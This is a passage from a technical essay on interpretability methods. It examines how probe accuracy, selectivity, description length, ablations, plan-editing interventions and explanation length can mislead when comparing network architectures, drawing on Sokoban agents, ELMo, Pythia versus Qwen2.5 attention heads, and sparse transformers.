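Bush and colleagues avoided some of these mismatches when they probed a different ResNet, with 24 blocks. It had 32 channels in every block, as many as each layer of their DRC agents, and they trained it for the same 250 million steps as their DRC(3,3). They trained a separate probe on each block's output, using either the activations at one square or those in the 3-by-3 patch around it, and trained baseline probes on the raw board.

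The single-square probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and then got worse, while those for the agent's movements improved until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the ResNet first computes how to move the boxes and then how the agent must move to do so. They plot the F1 scores without listing them, and they don't give this ResNet's solve rate. The experiment therefore shows which blocks the plan can be read from, but it can't support a comparison between agents of equal skill.

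The rise over the first ten blocks also shows that probe accuracy measures how easily a linear probe can extract the plan from one square. The tenth block can't contain any information about the board that the first block lacked, because each block of a ResNet works only from the output of the block before it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A probe score is therefore not very informative without a description of the probe.

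For their DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues list the F1 of every label. Averaging the five labels gives these macro F1 scores for box pushes:

| Source of the probe's input | One square | 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With single-square probes, the choice of layer changes the score by about seven points, while retraining the probe from a new starting point hardly changes it. Layer choice can matter more in other agents. In the nine-layer DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues found box plans clearly represented only in layers 6 to 8. A researcher who probed the third layer of both DRC agents would wrongly conclude that DRC(9,1) barely plans. Using the last layer of every network would disadvantage the 24-block ResNet, because its box plan is most readable less than halfway through.

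Comparing each network's best layer is fairer if researchers choose the layer on one set of levels and report the score on another. This method still gives a network with 24 layers more chances at a high score than one with three. Plotting the score at every layer avoids this choice and shows whether a plan is readable throughout a network or in only a few layers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to memorize. They studied ELMo, a language model, with probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the grammar of the language predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They define

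selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it did nearly as well on the control task, where the labels have no meaning. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

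Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison. Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe on both tasks. A comparison of two agents could reverse in the same way if the raw board is easier to read from one agent's representations than from the other's.

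A Sokoban version needs something in place of words. It could use the arrangement of walls, boxes and targets around a square, with a fixed random direction for each arrangement, or the square's position on the board. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls based on position, in language models rather than agents. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere, and early states succeed more often than late ones. The first control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

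The shuffled control would suit Sokoban well because boxes leave some squares much more often than others, so a probe could score above chance just by recognizing the square. Shuffling each square's labels across levels would show how accurate a probe can be from this alone. The shuffle has to keep each episode's labels together, because consecutive steps have nearly identical labels.

Control tasks would partly correct for the difference in probe inputs, 192 for DRC(3,3) and 1,024 for the ResNet. If the ResNet probe scores well because of its size, it should also score well on random labels. With invented control scores of 20% for DRC(3,3) and 45% for the ResNet, selectivity would be 66.4 and 39.5 points, and the two would no longer be nearly tied.

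But a high control score can have other causes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts labels from a language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite ranking. One possible explanation it discusses is that the representation can still be relevant to the control task even when the labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks because fixed random labels reward pure memorization and may not resemble the real problem at all.

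These objections matter more when the compared networks have different architectures. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but lower selectivity for the ResNet could mean that its plan is less readable, that its probe is bigger, or that it preserves the details of the board more clearly. Only the first would make the agent harder to interpret. Researchers can better use selectivity to choose a probe that can't memorize much, then apply that probe to both agents.

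### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations x_1, …, x_n, but only Alice has the labels y_1, …, y_n. If they share a probe that gives each label a probability p(y_i | x_i), Alice can send all the labels in about

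L = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

bits. A label that the probe confidently predicts costs almost nothing. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe at first, so the message must also cover the cost of getting it to him. An elaborate probe can predict the labels well and still produce a long message.

Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. The variational code treats each weight of the probe as uncertain, with a distribution β after training and an agreed distribution α before it. The length is

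L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)],

where θ stands for the probe's weights. KL(β‖α) measures how far training had to move the weights from the agreed starting distribution, and it is the cost of sending the probe. A weight that stays at its starting distribution adds nothing.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue through S − 1 further blocks:

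L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_j log₂ p_{θ_j}(block j+1 | activations),

where θ_j is the probe trained on the first j blocks. If the labels have a simple relationship to the activations, the probe learns it from a few blocks and the remaining ones are cheap to send.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the ELMo tasks, with a nonlinear probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the variational lengths in thousands of bits:

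| ELMo layer | Real task, accuracy | Control task, accuracy | Real task, length | Control task, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. Description length still distinguished the two tasks, because learning the random labels required a much more complex probe. In further tests with ten probe settings, description length was more stable than accuracy.

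The table also shows that two corrections for the same problem can disagree. Selectivity is higher for layer 2 than for layer 1 (7.9 points against 5.6), but description length for the real task is shorter, and therefore better, for layer 1. Layer 1 has lower selectivity because random labels are easier to memorize from it, whereas description length measures only how hard the real labels are to learn. Description length seems closer to what researchers want to know when they compare plans in two agents, because an agent whose plan is easy to learn should not score lower just because other things are also easy to learn from it.

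It also handles unequal widths better. The ResNet's 1,024 inputs would lengthen the variational code only if the probe needed many of them, and they would lengthen the online code if they made the probe learn more slowly. With either code, the length still depends on the amount of probe training data, so both agents need the same number of labelled squares. The blocks should contain whole levels because the formula for L assumes independent labels.

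The agents' labels may also be unequally difficult to send before any probe is involved. If 90% of the squares have the label "never" and the directions share the rest equally, a code that ignores the activations needs about 0.67 bits per square, far below the 2.32 bits of a code that treats all five labels as equally likely. An agent that pushes boxes over fewer squares has cheaper labels. Researchers could correct for this by reporting the share of bits saved,

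1 − L / (n H(y)),

where H(y) is the cost per label of the code that ignores the activations. This still leaves differences in how predictable the agents' decisions are. The Sokoban scores of Taufeeque and colleagues and of Bush and colleagues include neither selectivity nor description length, so nobody knows how the three agents would rank on these measures.

### Baselines and equal width

A simpler correction is to subtract the score of a probe on a baseline input. For Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3), the best single-square probe on the agent's activations scores 0.68 higher than a single-square probe on the raw board, but for 3-by-3 probes the gap is only 0.42. The activations are the same in both cases. The gaps differ because one square of the raw board shows only what is on that square, whereas the activations at one square already combine information from its surroundings. Part of the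 0.68 therefore reflects gathering information about nearby squares, which any convolutional network does.

An untrained copy of each agent could serve as a baseline for comparing architectures, because it gathers information from its surroundings in the same way as the trained agent and has the same input width. Researchers would show the copy the boards the trained agent encountered and keep the trained agent's labels. The probe's accuracy on the copy would then estimate how much of the result comes from the architecture alone.

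*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compares two architectures and includes both kinds of baseline. The networks are world models, which learn to predict how a game will unfold, rather than agents that choose moves. IRIS converts each frame of the game into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion network that narrows to a bottleneck in the middle and then widens. Zhang trained probes to read quantities such as the ball's position and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

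For the ball's horizontal position in the game Breakout, the best layers scored as follows:

| Probe | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.91 |

IRIS has a small lead with linear probes and none with nonlinear ones. The choice of layer matters much more. In IRIS, the linear score stays at about 0.85 through all ten transformer layers, while in DIAMOND it peaks at the bottleneck and falls to −0.27 in a later layer. A nonlinear probe scores 0.91 on that layer, so the information is still there, but a linear probe can't use it. Zhang calls the difference between nonlinear and linear scores a "selectivity gap", which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. A small gap means that the information is nearly linear, but it doesn't show whether the probe could have memorized random labels.

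Probes on both models scored above 0.99 for the paddle's position and the game score, but so did probes on the raw pixels, so these results are little evidence of what the models learned. The results for the ball are more informative, because probes on the pixels scored −1.31 and probes on the models scored higher.

The untrained baseline is harder to interpret. It scored −1.14 for the paddle, which a linear probe can read almost perfectly from the pixels, so the random weights had made the paddle unreadable. Subtracting such a baseline would favour whichever architecture scrambles its input most before training. Probes on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, whereas always predicting the average would score close to 0. This suggests that the linear probes were overfitting, which could affect the two models unequally if their layers differ in width. Reporting the raw and untrained baselines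 next to the trained score would be better than combining them into one number.

Researchers can also remove the width difference by giving both probes the same number of inputs. For the Sokoban agents, they could select the 192 most useful of the ResNet's 1,024 activations, using training levels only. The DRC's probe would then receive that agent's entire memory at a square, while the ResNet's probe would receive less than a fifth of its agent's activations. If the ResNet spreads its plan over many layers, this restriction would lower its score even though the whole plan is readable from the full set of activations. Plotting F1 against the number of inputs would show how much of the plan is readable in total and how many activations it takes to read it.

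### One channel or many

The number of activations needed is part of what people mean by interpretability. A plan that a probe can decode only by weighing hundreds of activations is harder to inspect than one that a person can see by displaying a single channel. The difference between the F1 of a probe on all channels and the F1 of the best single channel measures this:

spread = F1(all channels) − F1(best single channel).

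A spread near zero means that one channel contains everything the linear probe can extract. This is roughly true of the next action of DRC(3,3), where single channels did about as well as Taufeeque and colleagues' probe. The best channel reaches 85.1% and the probe 85.0% for "left", while the best channel reaches 91.7% and the probe 92.2% for "right".

The longer plan takes more channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies 20 channels of DRC(3,3) that track future box movements, between three and six for each direction. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, which lets the agent store two pushes in different directions from the same square. The researchers labelled the channels by inspecting them, and could not find a meaning for 21 of the network's 96. They found similar channels in four more training runs, so this organization is not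 unique to one network. They also report that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe's weights are an unreliable guide to where an agent stores its plan.

The ResNet has no published single-channel scores, but the 20.6-point gap between its best layer and all its layers suggests that its plan is more spread out than the DRC's. This may be because a DRC applies the same layers repeatedly, so it benefits from storing the plan in a format that those layers can both read and update, while each block of a ResNet can use its own format. If this is right, a person could find one agent's plan more easily than the other's, even though their F1 scores are nearly equal. Testing this would require single-channel and single-layer scores for both agents on the same levels.

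## What ablations and interventions measure

Ablations and interventions test whether an agent uses its plan, which probe scores can't show. Their results are also hard to compare across architectures, because the score depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activations, and a part of one network may have no real counterpart in the other.

### Choosing a replacement value

When a researcher ablates a part whose output on input x is a(x), the three most common replacements are:

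| Type | Replacement for a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of a(x′) over many inputs x′ |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) for one random input x′, repeated for many draws |

Mean ablation averages the activations and then measures one effect, whereas resample ablation measures many effects and then averages them, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out. With any of the three, researchers can express the damage as a share of the original performance:

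normalised effect = (baseline − ablated) / baseline.

An agent that solves 80% of levels normally and 60% without one of its layers has a normalised effect of 0.25 for that layer.

Setting a part's output to zero is arbitrary, since the part may never output anything close to zero in normal use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends mean or resample ablation because they keep activations closer to their usual range. These methods also delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. In Sokoban, mean ablation over many levels would remove information about where the boxes are but keep the information that the outer ring is always wall.

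Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating part of a network. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads the rest of the network, which may process the input as if it were a different one or receive a contradictory mixture that did not occur in training. Only deletion shows what the part contributed. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this "optimal ablation" on the language model GPT-2 small, using a task that involves identifying who receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Around nine tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation was therefore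 spoofing.

The harshest ablation method also varies between networks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation too aggressive because it required keeping more components to maintain high performance. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in convolutional networks that classify small images. Using zero ablation on both a DRC and a ResNet could therefore test one more harshly than the other.

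*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared zero ablation with mean ablation across five language models. For circuits made of whole components, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. But all five models are transformers, so the result doesn't show that the two methods would agree about the difference between a recurrent agent and a feedforward one.

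### Size, backups and weak baselines

Removing a larger part usually does more damage, whatever the part does. Li and Subramani correct for this by also removing a random set of components, with the same number of each type, from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / baseline accuracy.

When Li and Subramani used their main method to find circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two main kinds of component in a transformer, necessity averaged 0.56. This is not strong evidence that each circuit carries out its task, because removing the circuit of a different task did almost as much harm. The difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 29.4 points when they built the circuits from single neurons. The models and tasks were the same, so the size of the unit determined whether an ablation seemed to isolate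 something specific to the task.

Backup parts, by contrast, make a score too low. If two parts can do the same job, removing either one may change very little, so a network with many backups can look as if none of its parts matters much. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair in language models, and the CoinRun agent also had more than one way of detecting saws. Removing several parts together can expose the backups, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

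Activations outside their normal range cause more problems in agents than in networks that give a single answer, because one unusual move can lead to a board that the agent would never have reached by itself. A recurrent agent also carries the abnormal activations into its next move, whereas a ResNet computes each move from the board alone. Ablating a part for one step may therefore disrupt the DRC's computation for many steps but the ResNet's for only one.

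A weak network also has little performance to lose. One of Li and Subramani's tasks is to judge whether a logical expression is true or false. The language model Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on it, and guessing would score about 50%, so we can't learn anything about the circuit from the near-zero necessity they measured. Dividing the drop in score by the baseline minus the chance score would be better than dividing it by the baseline, which doesn't solve this problem. However, the result becomes unstable when the baseline is close to chance.

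Random moves almost never solve a Sokoban level, so chance is less of a concern there, but normalising can still change a comparison. Suppose an ablation lowers each agent's solve rate on medium levels by 20 percentage points. DRC(3,3) would fall from 76.6% to 56.6%, a normalised effect of 0.26, and the ResNet from 59.4% to 39.4%, an effect of 0.34. The ResNet's effect is larger because the same drop is a larger share of the levels it could solve. Researchers should report both the drop in percentage points and the normalised effect, because the normalised effect alone doesn't show the difference in skill.

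### Grouped-query attention

All of these problems arise in a recent comparison of language models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. A head's query is matched against the keys of earlier words to determine which ones are relevant, and their values determine what the head copies from them. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each group of several query heads shares one key-value head, so a layer with h query heads and n key-value heads has r = h/n query heads per group.

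Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention produces more concentrated circuits, which should make large models easier to study. The evidence comes from three Pythia models, which use standard attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In the main task, a model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and should continue with "Mary". Its performance is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Venkatesh removed one head at a time and recorded the largest drop. The last column divides that drop by the baseline:

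| Model | Baseline | Top-head effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 198% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 136% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 120% |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, the top-head effect is 1.860 for Qwen2.5 and 0.231 for Pythia, a ratio of 8. But Qwen2.5 had a much larger logit difference to begin with, and after normalising for this, the ratio is 2.4.

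Even 2.4 is a rough figure, because Venkatesh scored the heads on only 20 sentences. A separate check of the top heads, probably on the full 500 sentences, gives drops of 138%, 175% and 90% for the three Qwen2.5 models, in order of size, instead of 198%, 136% and 120%. There is no such check for Pythia.

A drop of more than 100% means that the model now gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Losing all information about the recipient would make the two names equally likely, which is a drop of exactly 100%. Any drop beyond that must come from something else, such as spoofing or other heads that favour the wrong name.

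The two families also differ in how much each ablation removes. As Venkatesh notes, removing one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it. Six query heads share each key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and seven do in the other two Qwen2.5 models. The rankings suggest that the ablations removed whole groups. For factual recall, another of the tasks, the top heads in the three Qwen2.5 models are numbers 7, 6 and 0, counting from zero. Each is the first query head in its group, as expected if all the heads in a group had identical scores.

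This matters for the study's other measure, the number of ablations needed to cause 80% damage. Pythia-1.4B has 384 query heads in total and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336. If each Qwen2.5 ablation removes a group of six, the results at this size become:

| Task | Ablations, Pythia | Ablations, Qwen2.5 | Query heads removed, Pythia | Query heads removed, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 2 | 1 | 2 (0.5%) | 6 (1.8%) |
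| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 | 22 (5.7%) | 6 to 36 (1.8–10.7%) |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 1 | 50 (13.0%) | 6 (1.8%) |

The second row gives a range because it is unclear whether the six ablations fell in the same group or in different ones. Qwen2.5 is more concentrated on all three tasks if we count ablations. If we count query heads instead, it is less concentrated on the first task and still much more concentrated on the third, while the comparison on the second is uncertain. Someone trying to understand the mechanism would have to examine the query heads, so counting them seems closer to measuring the work involved.

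The large difference in factual recall has other possible causes. Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete and gave Qwen2.5 questions to answer. The facts also differed, because each family was tested on those that all three of its models could recall, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. The choice of facts can matter a great deal, since Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared facts but only four on all the facts it could recall.

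In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head is in the first layer for both factual recall and naming the recipient. Every later layer depends on the first one, so this head may do something that almost any task needs. The control for the recipient task removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that removing a head isn't always harmful, but not that the first-layer head is specific to the task. A better control would remove a different first-layer head, and also test the model on an unrelated task with the original head removed.

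The second task, continuing a repeated sequence, shows the problem of a weak baseline. Pythia-160M did worse on it than random guessing, and removing 20 heads did not meaningfully reduce its performance. The model had no ability on this task to lose, so the result is not evidence of a widely spread circuit. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of ablations needed to disrupt factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, giving eight in one passage and one in the results table. Only the figure of eight would support Venkatesh's claim that factual recall suddenly becomes concentrated between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

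Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, training recipe and tokenizer (the program that splits text into units), and that isolating the effect of attention would take matched models. These models would train on the same data in the same order and differ only in whether query heads share keys and values. Sharing removes some parameters, so researchers would need to add them back elsewhere or show that the difference in size doesn't matter. They would train several copies of each model and compare them at equal loss on the same prompts. They would also remove equal numbers of query heads from each model, which means removing heads from the standard model in groups of six or seven.

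*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) offers a related hypothesis about another design, in which a layer derives all its keys and values from one compressed vector. In the model it examines, the heads that continue repeated sequences were concentrated in a single layer, whereas earlier research on standard attention found them in several. The paper suggests that the shared vector is the cause, but testing this would also require twins.

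### Editing plans in Sokoban agents

For the Sokoban agents, the main causal evidence comes from interventions that change a plan instead of removing a part. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations of DRC(3,3) with the help of their probes. For a probe with weights p, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖².

The intervention makes the smallest change that raises the probe's output for the chosen direction to at least α, the strength of the edit. It also sets the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero. The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent's behaviour then changes as intended.

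They ran these tests on hard levels. Besides the box-direction and agent-direction probes, they used two that predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next. The "best case" tries three alternatives and counts a success if any of them works. The last column is a calculation of how often at least one of three independent attempts would succeed, given the average effect:

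| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best case | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

The agent-direction probe has an F1 of 72.3%, but its edits change behaviour in only 7.1% of cases on average. The agent may work out its moves from its plan for the boxes, in which case changing only the agent-direction information would have little effect. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that they edit only the current square, which leaves contradictory information in the activations for other squares. A low causal effect could therefore mean the agent doesn't use the information, or that the edit was incomplete.

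Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score because the agent seemed to resist edits that would obviously get a box stuck. The last column shows that having three chances could by itself produce most of the increase. Researchers should therefore never compare a best-case score for one agent with an average score for another.

Bush and colleagues got very different results from their own DRC(3,3). They designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent or a box could follow, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of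 similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's own movement succeeded at least 90% of the time, compared with 7.1% for Taufeeque and colleagues. The two agents are separate networks and the two probes define the agent's direction slightly differently, but the tests differ much more. Bush and colleagues gave the agent two workable routes and repeatedly edited several squares, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square in a difficult level. If a DRC were tested in one way and a ResNet in the other, the difference in their results would mostly reflect the tests.

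Success rates also need to be compared with those of random vectors. Editing the box's route in the first layer succeeded 56.2% of the time, but random vectors succeeded 31.5% of the time, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. This 25-point difference is much less impressive than the 77-point difference in the third layer.

### Edit strength

An edit can be too weak to change the plan, or so strong that it pushes the activations far from normal and the agent behaves erratically. Bush and colleagues found that interventions were less successful in both cases. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each probe and chose α = 30 for box directions and α = 10 for agent directions.

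The right intervention strength also differs between architectures. Bush and colleagues could add the probe's vectors to DRC(3,3) at their original size, but had to multiply them by four for the nine-layer DRC(9,1) and their 24-block ResNet. If they had kept the original size, they might have concluded that these two agents don't use their plans.

Tuning can therefore make two architectures look different when they aren't. If researchers try 20 strengths on the recurrent agent and two on the feedforward one, the recurrent agent will probably get a higher score even if both are equally easy to steer. Researchers should try the same number of strengths on each agent, over a range that suits the size of its activations. As with the choice of a probe's layer, they should tune the strength on one set of levels and report the result on another. A plot of success against strength would also show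 whether an agent responds over a wide range of strengths or only at one.

With their larger edits, Bush and colleagues could also steer the ResNet. Edits to both the agent's route and the box's route were very successful in the first block, although the probes for both were more accurate in later blocks. They suggest that the ResNet forms a first plan in its earliest block and then refines it, which would make the early version easier to change. Edits in the first block may also work better because they have 23 more blocks in which to spread to the rest of the plan, while edits near the end have almost none. In later blocks, edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to the box's route, which fits the idea that the ResNet plans the box movements first.

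A similar mismatch appeared in DRC(9,1). Edits to the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was somewhat more accurate in layer 8. In both agents, choosing the layer with the best probe score would have made the plan look less influential than it was.

These experiments show that a feedforward agent can use a plan that a linear probe can read, but not whether the agent is easier or harder to steer than a DRC. Bush and colleagues plot the success rates of the ResNet edits but don't list the values. Taufeeque and colleagues call the plan in their own ResNet causal in their introduction, but they report only probe results for it.

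### Matching units across architectures

A DRC and a ResNet also lack equivalent parts in which to make equal edits. DRC(3,3) and the nine-block ResNet both have nine stages of computation per move, but the DRC runs the same three layers three times. Removing one DRC layer's weights therefore affects three stages, whereas removing one ResNet block affects one.

A researcher could instead ablate a DRC layer during a single pass, or tick. That affects one stage, but the layer runs again in the next tick and receives the encoded board each time, so it may be able to rebuild what was lost. A ResNet block runs once per move, so only the blocks after it can compensate. The DRC might then seem to have more backup parts only because it repeats its computation.

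Repeated edits cause the reverse problem. An edit to the ResNet affects only one move, but an edit to the DRC changes its memory, and some of that change may remain when the researcher makes the next edit. Editing at every step could therefore produce a larger cumulative change in the DRC than in the ResNet, even if each edit is the same size.

Researchers could match the units by their share of the activations, the parameters or the computation for one move, but each choice gives a different pairing. They could also remove everything a probe can read about the plan from every layer of both agents, then compare how many levels each agent still solves. This functional matching avoids pairing layers with blocks, but the result then depends on how completely each probe captures its agent's plan. A ranking is more credible if two or three kinds of matching produce it.

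Some measures for one architecture have no counterpart in another. Thinking steps improve the plan of DRC(3,3), and Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of them raise its solve rate by 4.7%. This improvement could be used to measure how clearly an agent's planning unfolds over time, but a ResNet would always score zero, however well it plans, because its activations don't change during thinking steps. A measure based on pacing in circles would have the same problem.

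The closest measure that applies to both agents is how much the plan improves during a single move, from tick to tick in the DRC and from block to block in the ResNet. The comparison is still uneven, because the same probe can be used on a DRC layer at every tick, while the ResNet may need a new probe for every block.

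## What explanation length measures

Ablations and interventions can show which parts of an agent matter, but not how much a person has to take in to understand them. Explanation length, the size of the smallest explanation that is accurate enough, is an attempt to measure that. For a given network and task, it is

L(e) = min { size(x) : error(x) ≤ e },

where x is a candidate explanation, size(x) is its number of parts, error(x) is how far it falls short of the network on the task, and e is the largest error that the researcher permits.

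### What the length depends on

The permitted error can decide which of two agents has the shorter explanation. Suppose that agent A follows a simple rule with many exceptions, while agent B uses one moderately complicated method for everything. Their explanations might have these invented numbers of parts:

| Permitted error | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 80 |
| 5% | 150 | 100 |
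| 1% | 900 | 120 |

Agent A is easier to explain roughly, and agent B is easier to explain exactly. Comparing them at a single value of e would hide this.

Researchers also have to choose whether to measure error against the network's own outputs or against the correct answers. A circuit that solves a puzzle the full network fails is wrong as an explanation of the network, but it scores well against the correct answers.

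Explanation length also depends on what counts as a part, because an attention head can count as one part or as thousands of weights. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and asked whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same circuit. The overlap was high when they compared sets of attention heads, but low when they compared groups of connections. Even the overlap between heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Circuit sizes were steadier than overlap. The ranking of training conditions by size stayed the same when they extracted the most compact kind of circuit again and, for two broader kinds, whether they treated a head's query and key as one part or two.

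Nobody can check every possible explanation, so a measured length is only an upper bound on L(e). A better search can lower it without any change to the network. For example, Li and Janson found smaller circuits with lower loss by replacing removed parts with optimal constants than by using earlier ablation methods. If a search method suits one architecture better, that architecture will seem to have shorter explanations.

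The task sets the scope of the explanation. An explanation of how an agent pushes one box down a corridor needs fewer parts than an explanation of how it solves hard levels with four boxes, so a short explanation on an easy task provides little information about the whole agent.

### How skill affects length

Plan probes probably favour the stronger of two agents, but explanation length may favour the weaker one. A CoinRun agent that always runs right would complete a few levels, and one sentence would explain its behaviour. An agent that also avoids saws, enemies and lava needs a longer explanation because it does more.

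Some evidence from transformers fits this. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that training on more text improved their models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Sheng and Fu found that the models whose accuracy on multi-rule proofs rose most during reinforcement learning also had the largest share of new parts in their multi-rule circuits, meaning parts absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these parts from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on multi-rule proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single rules.

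Skill can also shorten an explanation. An explanation of an agent that has memorized 100 levels may need a separate entry for each level, while an explanation of one that has learned a general method only needs to describe the method. The effect of skill on length therefore depends on whether the agent improved by adding special cases or by replacing them with a general method.

How researchers set the permitted error creates another bias. Suppose they remove parts of each Sokoban agent until it solves only 55% of medium levels. DRC(3,3) normally solves 76.6%, so it can lose about 22 points, while the ResNet normally solves 59.4% and can lose only about four. The DRC's explanation could be shorter because it may leave out more of what the agent does. Requiring each agent to keep 90% of its own solve rate would remove this advantage, but the DRC's explanation would then have to cover more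 solved levels (68.9% against 53.5%).

### Sparse and dense transformers

Gao and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison of explanation lengths, although they studied language models, not agents. They trained transformers on Python code and made some of them weight-sparse by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

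They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

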